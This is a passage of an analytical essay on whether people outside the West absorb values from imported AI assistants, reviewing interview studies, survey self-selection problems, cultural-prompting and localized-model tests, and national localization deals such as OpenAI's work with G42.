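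A journalist writing about Uganda asked ChatGPT for a feature supporting the president's statements against LGBTQ people and received what felt like a lecture on LGBTQ rights. "ChatGPT tells you what ChatGPT thinks is right", the journalist concluded. The journalist recognized the value and rejected it. Most of the journalists Gondwe interviewed said they supported gender rights, and this one may have held the president's view or may just have had a story to file. A chat log would show the same request in either case.

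Other journalists rejected the output because it lacked detail. One asked for a feature on the Zambian president's abolition of the death penalty and got something that read like Wikipedia. Another found that ChatGPT had no information about events in the local community and decided it was for "big media like CNN, BBC, and Aljazeera". A third looked up the information on Google and used ChatGPT only to organize it. That is a sensible way to keep an assistant's portrayal of Africa out of the facts of a story, but the assistant's output still determines what comes first and what is treated as background.

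Gondwe sees an opportunity in these shortcomings, since journalists who can't rely on the tool have to supply their own material. But a journalist who discards a story for being shallow has not rejected its values. Assistants have improved a great deal since early 2023, and journalists would find it much harder to discard a fluent, well-informed feature that still ends with corruption.

The people Gondwe interviewed in January did not know that ChatGPT could be wrong. Later interviewees had learned to distrust it. One distrusted it because it had told a friend that 12.4 percent of 142,800 was 17,744.32, which is about 37 too high.

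The journalists also had blind spots unrelated to ChatGPT. When they gathered comments from the public, they generally ignored those in local languages, or in a mix of these with English or French, because they considered them unprofessional. A Zambian journalist said that the mixed language of the Copperbelt, a mining province, resembled hooliganism. Gondwe explains that people there developed it partly as a protest against hardship. An assistant that prefers standard English would hardly seem foreign to these journalists, who already apply the same standard. Schiller would have recognized this pattern, in which a local elite enforces an imported norm long after the colonial power has gone. A researcher who found the norm among ChatGPT users today could easily attribute it to ChatGPT rather than to colonial rule.

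### Checking facts and missing a lean

More recent interviews cover users who have had years to get used to assistants. In *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is*, Viana, Erickson and colleagues (2026) interviewed 36 graduate students who work at an American university. All but one actively used assistants, and 15 spoke English as a foreign language. The students no longer live abroad, but many grew up outside the culture that shaped the assistants they use.

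| What participants reported | English as a foreign language (15) | Native English speakers (21) |
|---|---|---|
| Invented facts or sources | 15 | 20 |
| Bias | 6 | 11 |
| Checking replies against other sources | 12 | 19 |
| Comparing several assistants | 7 | 5 |
| Giving up on the assistant for some tasks | 6 | 16 |
| Using it to make up for a disadvantage in English | 9 | 0 |

Nearly everyone had caught an assistant making things up, but only 17 of the 36 participants reported bias, even though the interviewers asked about strange assumptions and stereotypes. Some may have had no bias to report, since an assistant has few chances to express a view of family life while fixing statistical code. But people can also detect a false fact more easily than bias. They can look up a citation, but the accountant could not look up how much space a reply should have given to her parents.

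One student opened several assistants at once and compared their answers. Students who spoke English as a foreign language did this more often than native speakers, though the numbers are too small for the difference to mean much. Comparing assistants is a good way to catch random mistakes, but if they all lean the same way, as all 20 models did in the tests by Haslett and colleagues, their agreement will only make that leaning look like common sense.

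Users may notice an error only when it causes trouble. A native speaker in the sample accepted code for a graph that looked exactly as expected, and only discovered that the assistant had invented the data when the graph would not change. Advice that favours independence never fails this visibly, because a user who takes or declines the job in Toronto never sees how the other choice would have turned out.

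Users in other interviews and surveys also complained more about accuracy than about values. *Human-AI in affordance perspective* (2025) reports on nine Indonesians who had used ChatGPT for more than a year. They treated it as a search engine, a source of confidence or a friend. The skilled ones rewrote their prompts until the answers suited them, and some users swore at it when answers were wrong or irrelevant. Several of the users' worries were about becoming dependent on it.

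*ChatGPT and Co-Constructed Learning* (Day, 2026) reports that 103 postgraduates at a university in China set up with a British partner saw ChatGPT as an assistant whose work needed checking, not as a substitute for learning. They were already studying in English, under British rules about assessment and referencing. If their ideas about good argument became more British during the degree, the university would be a more likely cause than the chatbot.

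The clearest case of reinterpretation comes from a doctoral student from Burma whom Viana and colleagues interviewed. The student argued that Western scholars had long controlled academic publishing through English, which shut out Burmese people with good ideas. The student saw ChatGPT as a way around this, because people could write "in our own culture, in our own style" and have it convert the text for a global audience. The student compared ChatGPT to a calculator, described its use in the methods section of a paper, and defended the choice when a committee objected.

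Here an American product helps make an argument against Western dominance, nearly the opposite of what Schiller predicted. Yet the conversion is also where bias is most likely to enter. Cultural detail can be lost, as the Diwali texts in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues suggest. The Burmese student could read the converted text and restore any lost detail, but a reader abroad would see only the final version.

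Another foreign student used ChatGPT to prepare for opening an American bank account and to translate ideas into English, but needed it less as their English improved. This suggests that some kinds of exposure are limited, because people who use an assistant to cope with a new country may stop once they know how things work there. By then, though, they will have learned many of the country's habits from their neighbours.

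Viana and colleagues warn against treating continued use as approval. Seventeen participants said they used the assistant partly because of their institutions' demands, and 15 partly because their peers used it. Many distrusted the assistant and worked hard to check it, but thought they would fall behind without it. The same may be true of some of the young Brazilians who use AI every day. Their use could fit Schiller's account of institutions but be weak evidence of their own values.

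### Why comparing users with non-users would mislead

None of these studies measured the values of users abroad before they started using an assistant and again years later. None compared places that gained access at different times, as Jensen and Oster did with cable television. Qiu and colleagues followed individual users across changes of model, but they tracked the topics people wrote about rather than their values. Observation of everyday use has so far produced no direct evidence for or against lasting absorption.

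A survey comparing the values of users and non-users could not easily fill the gap, because self-selection would make the results hard to interpret, as it did in the surveys of American television in Greece. Suppose that among 1,000 young Nigerians, 500 put independence first and 500 put family first. Suppose also that 60 percent of the first group and 30 percent of the second use an assistant every week, and that it has no effect on anyone's values. About 67 percent of the weekly users would still put independence first, compared with about 36 percent of the others.

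| | Put independence first | Put family first | Share putting independence first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly users | 300 | 150 | 67% |
| Everyone else | 200 | 350 | 36% |

Users would be 30 percentage points more likely to put independence first, entirely because of who chose to use the assistant. The Gallup survey has a real example of this ambiguity. Young people who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but the researchers say they cannot tell whether loneliness led people to AI, AI affected their social lives, or something else explains both.

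Statistical adjustment can correct only for differences the survey measured. Researchers can compare users and non-users of the same age, education and income in the same city, but they probably won't know who was already planning to emigrate, or whose parents had always encouraged them to make their own decisions.

Self-selection can also hide an effect. If eldest children use assistants more because they handle the family's forms, school applications and hospital letters, users might start out more devoted to their families than non-users. Even if an assistant then made them noticeably more individualist, a later survey could find no difference between the groups.

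Following the same people over time controls for fixed differences between them, but not for differences in how they were already changing. People often take up a new tool at a turning point, such as starting university, moving to a city or looking for work abroad. The accountant began asking about Toronto because she had a job offer there. If her values look different in two years, a researcher would have to separate the assistant's influence from that of the offer, the move and her father's illness.

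## Whether localization changes what users take up

If users do absorb values from an imported assistant, a developer or a government could try to prevent it through localization, which means adapting the assistant's language, content or behaviour to a country. Localization acts on the first step in absorption, the values the assistant expresses. An assistant that already weighs family duty the way people in Lagos do has few foreign values to pass on to users there. Researchers have tested several times whether localization changes what a model writes, but they have hardly studied how it affects users.

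### Four kinds of localization

Some kinds of localization go much deeper than others, and different people control them.

| Kind | What it alters | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Translating the interface | The language of menus and replies | The developer, and users who write in their own language |
| Cultural prompting | The instructions a model receives before it answers | The user, or an operator such as a bank |
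| Tuning on local data or ratings | The model's own tendencies, through further training | Whoever picks the texts and hires the raters |
| Building a model at home | Potentially everything, from the first training text onward | The company or government that pays for it |

Of the ways to localize an assistant, translation changes its values least. The audits found that GPT-5.4's answers in other languages were no closer to local opinion than its English ones, and translation may even remove local detail. *Which India Survives Translation?* (2026) describes an earlier study in which 108 annotators from 71 regions of India annotated AI-written stories. The English stories contained more culturally specific material than those in Indian languages, apparently because the models drew less on local culture when not writing in English.

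Language is also an imprecise guide to a country's values. Tao and colleagues point out that Arabic, Spanish and English are each spoken in many countries with different values. The accountant writes to her assistant in English, so translation would do nothing for her.

### GPT-4o as a Jordanian and as a Finn

Cultural prompting takes almost no effort, and Tao and colleagues ran the best-known test of it. They used ten survey questions to place 107 countries on the Inglehart–Welzel map. The map's two axes, for self-expression and secular values, come from principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of answers that best account for the differences between people. Together they account for only 39 percent of the variation.

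The researchers then put the same ten questions to each GPT model in ten wordings, averaged its position, and measured the straight-line distance to each country:

distance = √[(model's x − country's x)² + (model's y − country's y)²].

With no country in the prompt, GPT-4o was 4.10 units from Jordan. A hypothetical model 4.0 units further toward self-expression and 0.9 units more secular than Jordan would be that far away, since √(4.0² + 0.9²) = 4.10. When the researchers told GPT-4o that it was an average person born and living in Jordan, the distance fell 91 percent, to 0.36.

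| Country | Distance without cultural prompting | Distance with it |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 4.10 | 0.36 |
| Taiwan | 2.40 | 3.94 |
| Switzerland | 0.45 | 2.48 |
| Finland | 0.20 | 2.43 |
| Average of all 107 | 2.42 | 1.57 |

Telling GPT-4o to answer as a person from a particular country brought its answers closer to that country's average for about 76 of 107 countries (71 percent). For the rest, the prompt made no improvement or made the match worse. GPT-4o's default answers were already almost identical to the average Finn's, for example, and they moved away when it was told to answer as a Finn. One plausible explanation is that naming a country makes the model exaggerate that country's supposedly distinctive traits. That would help with Jordan, which is far from the model's defaults, but hurt with Finland, which is close to them.

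These figures are dated, since the newest model in the study is from May 2024. Cultural prompting cut the average distance by 12 percent for GPT-3, 16 percent for GPT-3.5, and 35 to 39 percent for the three models that followed, with no sign of steady improvement after GPT-4.

### Cultural prompting on current models

A real user seeking advice is more likely to mention where they live than to ask a model to impersonate a Jordanian. Wedgwood and colleagues compared three ways of naming a country in a prompt: the user says "I am from Egypt", tells the model to answer as if it were from Egypt, or asks it to predict how an Egyptian would answer. Their published averages imply the following reductions in the gap between each model's ordinary English answers and local opinion.

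| Model | User names own country | Model plays a local person | Model predicts a local person's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2% | 9% | 21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10% | 16% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Qwen3-235B | −2% | 6% | 11% |

GPT-5.4 evidently has more information about local opinion than it uses when a user just names a country. That isn't necessarily a fault, since the user may not want the average local view.

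Even the models' predictions are crude, and they seem to reflect countries' reputations more than their people's opinions. When GPT-5.4 predicted local answers, its answers moved by 0.261 on the 0-to-1 scale but ended only 0.073 closer to the surveys. The largest gains were on religion, and three of the four models did best on Jordan. On trust in institutions, GPT-5.4 greatly overestimated Indians' reported trust and failed to predict the unusually high trust that Chinese respondents report.

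*The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) used a different measure, adding up each model's distance from several countries on Hofstede's dimensions of national culture. Cultural prompting cut GPT-5's total from 1,174 to 1,006, or 14 percent, and Claude Opus 4's by 11 percent. (The paper reports slightly higher percentages because it divides by the total after prompting.) GPT-4's total was 710 without any prompting, so a newer model with cultural prompting can still be further from these countries than an older one without it.

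The same tables show possible stereotyping. When GPT-5 answered as a Japanese person and then as a Chinese person, its scores on four of the six dimensions differed by at most four points. If real Japanese and Chinese people differ more than that, the model was giving generic East Asian answers in both cases.

### Training on local text, and building at home

Prompts are temporary and most users never write one, whereas further training changes the model for everybody. Several countries have paid for models of their own. *Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2025) quotes the goal set for Nanda, a Hindi model, to "usher in a culturally-aware AI era", and reports that the makers of Jais, an Arabic model, present it as preserving Arabic culture.

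Researchers tested six Indian models, including Nanda, against six global ones. They measured values with the World Values Survey and 94 opinion questions on which Indians and Americans differ, and they also tested everyday practices such as table manners. The Indian models matched Indian culture no better than the global ones did. The average American respondent's answers were closer to Indian values than any Indian model's were, and some Indian models matched Indian culture less well than the foreign models they were built from.

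The researchers blame a shortage of Indian material, especially in the first phase of training. Later phases may worsen the shortage. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) cites work on a "cultural data funnel", in which explicit cultural content becomes scarcer at each stage from fine-tuning onward. If so, a ministry that buys a foreign model and tunes it on a few thousand local dialogues is adding a small amount of local material to a very large foreign base.

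AceGPT, the Arabic-focused model that refused the question on national pride, provides similar evidence. When Nguyen and Ahmad used the midpoint of the scale for the missing answer, the model's nearest neighbours on the map were in East Asia and Eastern Europe. They offer this result only as an illustration, and they asked every question in English, which is hardly a fair test of an Arabic-focused model.

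Wedgwood and colleagues also tested Jais, Russia's YandexGPT and Airavata, a Hindi model, and none beat GPT-5.4 or Gemini at predicting answers in its home language. For three Arabic-speaking countries, asking for a prediction brought GPT-5.4's answers 0.114 closer to local opinion and pushed Jais's 0.022 further away. This evidence against home-built models is limited because the score measures improvement over the model's own English answers, so a model whose English answers were already close to local opinion would have little room to improve. The versions of Jais and YandexGPT tested were also small, with about eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and a small model may be worse at following the instruction.

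A richer builder might do better, though China has money and large models, and its models still answer more like Americans. The failure of these projects so far shows that local ownership and a local language aren't enough to produce the remedy, but it doesn't rule out the remedy itself.

### What local people would teach it

Even a developer that could collect enough local material would have to decide whose values to collect, and how. Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, built a dataset called Re³Culture to study those choices. They recruited more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, at least 150 from each, and screened them for long experience of the culture. Participants chose realistic dilemmas that they thought revealed something about their culture, ranked the values at stake, and wrote the reply they considered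 right. They did this once from their own perspective and once based on what their community expects.

A company that localizes an assistant by having local people rate its replies would mostly learn which replies they find useful, and little about their values. Yao and colleagues examined an existing collection of conversations on values and controversial subjects, in which people picked the reply they preferred and explained why. In their explanations, 11.4 percent mentioned agreement with the reply's values, while 55.7 percent mentioned helpfulness.

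Questionnaires aren't much better at predicting what people will prioritize in a particular situation. Participants' answers to a standard values questionnaire predicted which of two values they would rank higher in a concrete dilemma about 53 percent of the time, against 50 percent for guessing. The method may explain some of this weakness, since a language model had to translate participants' own terms into Schwartz's categories. But priorities also changed with the subject. Participants gave conformity more weight than self-direction in questions of law and rights (0.201 against 0.153), but gave self-direction about three times the weight of conformity in personal life choices (0.361 against 0.115). An assistant tuned to be "collectivist" on every subject would misjudge these people on questions like the accountant's.

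Differences within a country also complicate localization. On Schwartz's values, the average gap between demographic groups within one culture was 0.306, nearly as large as the 0.354 between cultures. When Yao and colleagues told models to answer as members of each community, the answers varied less than real people's and were more like those of adults under 45 than those of older adults. The models' answers were also closer to what participants thought their community expected than to what participants themselves valued.

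People can be wrong about what their neighbours think, and shared beliefs about "our values" may lag behind individuals' current views. An assistant that repeats those beliefs to millions of users could make an old norm look more popular than it is. Jeripity Venkata interprets the result for Japan as an outdated stereotype, but that interpretation depends on the faulty survey anchors.

### Do users want it?

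Yao and colleagues also asked people in the four countries whether they want assistants that fit their culture's values. More than 80 percent called this at least "somewhat necessary", and most said it would make them more willing to use an assistant for subjects such as ethics, personal advice and emotional support. Their reasons for avoiding AI on such subjects included its lack of personal context, its unreliability or bias, and a mismatch with their values.

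That looks like the cultural proximity Straubhaar described, but the figure probably overstates the preference. "Somewhat necessary" is a low bar, and few people would say they want an assistant that ignores their culture. The results pool four countries that may differ widely. The questions are listed with the study's screening questionnaire, so many respondents were probably applicants to a project on cultural values. Respondents also didn't have to give anything up to get local values, and a Singaporean who wants them might still choose a foreign assistant that writes better code.

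### What developers promise and governments ask for

OpenAI made the question of how far to adapt a model central to its dealings with governments when it launched OpenAI for Countries in May 2025. Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025) reported that the company promised AI "of, by and for the needs of each particular country", but that nobody knew how much customization OpenAI would allow.

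OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (February 2026) describes a pilot version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that uses the local curriculum and teaching methods. In every country, OpenAI will not let its models enable persecution or mass surveillance, or undermine people's autonomy. In products it offers directly to consumers, localization may change language or tone but "cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented". If the law requires an omission, the reply must state what type of information is missing and why.

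The policy is clearest about facts and least clear about values. It lists "cultural norms and values" among the things a locally relevant assistant should reflect, but the accountant's complaint doesn't fit its distinction between tone and fact. Four paragraphs on her career and one on her parents contain no false statement, and the policy doesn't settle whether a Nigerian version could reverse those proportions. The disclosure rule wouldn't help her either, because it covers added or removed information, and a change of emphasis may involve neither.

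A project in the United Arab Emirates is a harder test of the policy than Estonia. Semafor's *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* reported that OpenAI was working with the Emirati company G42 on a version fluent in the local Arabic dialect, possibly with content restrictions. One person who had worked on it said the UAE hoped the chatbot's political line would be consistent with the monarchy's. G42's chairman is the president's brother and the country's national security adviser.

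Amrani (2026), in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*, quotes the report's statement that the version is for the government's own use, and wonders why the UAE doesn't rely on its existing models. eWeek's *OpenAI Looks to Localize ChatGPT for UAE Market* suggests the reason is that building a leading model from scratch is extremely expensive. The Decoder's *OpenAI's UAE deal with G42 shows AI models are cultural products* adds that OpenAI chose fine-tuning over retraining to save money.

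If the version is only for government use, the promises about consumer products may not cover it, and a civil servant might never learn what it leaves out. Ordinary users would still have the global ChatGPT, adjusted to Emirati law, to compare it with.

Schiller expected foreign powers to work through a country's elite, and here the elite is a customer that can ask for changes. The localized assistant might reflect fewer American values and still not reflect its users' values. A Sudanese driver or a Keralan nurse in Abu Dhabi has no more say over the Emirati version than over the Californian one. It also matters which institution asks for the changes. Parents and teachers can at least read and dispute a curriculum, because it is a public document, but they can't do the same with a political line passed to a contractor.

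### Whether a familiar assistant has more influence

An assistant that seems foreign can put users on their guard, as it did the Latin Americans who found an assistant inauthentic even when it was supposed to represent their own country. Localization might remove that protection. If an assistant uses the local dialect and expresses local views about grandmothers, users may come to trust it and then accept whatever other values are built into it.

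Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2025), in *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, tested part of this question with 1,000 adults in the UK. Each participant spent three to five minutes discussing a subject such as taxes on the rich or gender quotas with a GPT-5 model that the researchers had told to argue for or against it. Participants rated a model that shared their opinion as more trustworthy, competent, warm and persuasive, but it changed their opinions less than a model that disagreed with them.

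So the argument is right that agreement wins trust, but the assistant people trusted was not the one that changed their views. Some of this result may be regression to the mean, which is also a possible problem in the Hong Kong experiment. Here it would look like persuasion when the model opposed people and like resistance when it agreed with them. Eder and colleagues considered whether participants' views were already too close to the end of the scale to shift further, but only 3 percent were at the end.

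Other experiments also found that trust did not reliably predict influence. The American adults whose priorities shifted after ten minutes with a chatbot were not reliably the ones who trusted it most. Labeling a chatbot as Chinese lowered trust in its intentions but did not make it detectably less persuasive. A more familiar manner does not win trust everywhere, either. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025), whose first study covered 1,100 people in ten countries, found that design choices that build trust in some populations may undermine it in others.

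None of these experiments tests the case that should worry people most, in which a localized assistant shares a user's views on marriage and ageing parents for a year and only then offers an opinion on an election. Eder's assistant agreed or disagreed with participants about the question under discussion. Nobody has tested whether trust built on one subject carries over to another. An experimenter could do so by matching an assistant to each user's views on family questions, then randomly assigning it to argue for or against an unrelated policy.

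Localization could also increase influence by increasing use. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each conversation with a localized assistant shifts people 20 percent less, because it contains less that is foreign, but they bring it 50 percent more questions about their lives. If the shifts simply add up, the total influence is 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 times what it was. The 50 percent increase isn't far-fetched, because the respondents in the four Asian countries said they would use a better-fitting assistant more for these subjects.

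### Users' values with and without localization

Almost every result on localization concerns a model's output. Tao and colleagues, Wedgwood and colleagues, and the tests of Indian models all compare models' answers with surveys. The UK experiment measured people's opinions but did not test a localized model. No study appears to have compared users' values with a localized assistant and with an ordinary one.

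The closest evidence comes from a second part of *Fluent but Foreign*. Agarwal and colleagues gave 115 Indians the writing tasks from the experiment with Indian and American writers, with suggestions from either an Indian or a global model. Suggestions from both models made the writing more Westernized or exoticized it, so that it described Indian life as an outsider might. The study compared the participants' essays but not their value priorities.

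Even with a values questionnaire, the study could not have shown how localization affects users, because the Indian models leaned much the same way as the global ones. Both groups of writers got a similar slant, although one group's models had local names. A fair comparison needs an assistant whose advice, and not just its survey answers, is measurably closer to what its users value.
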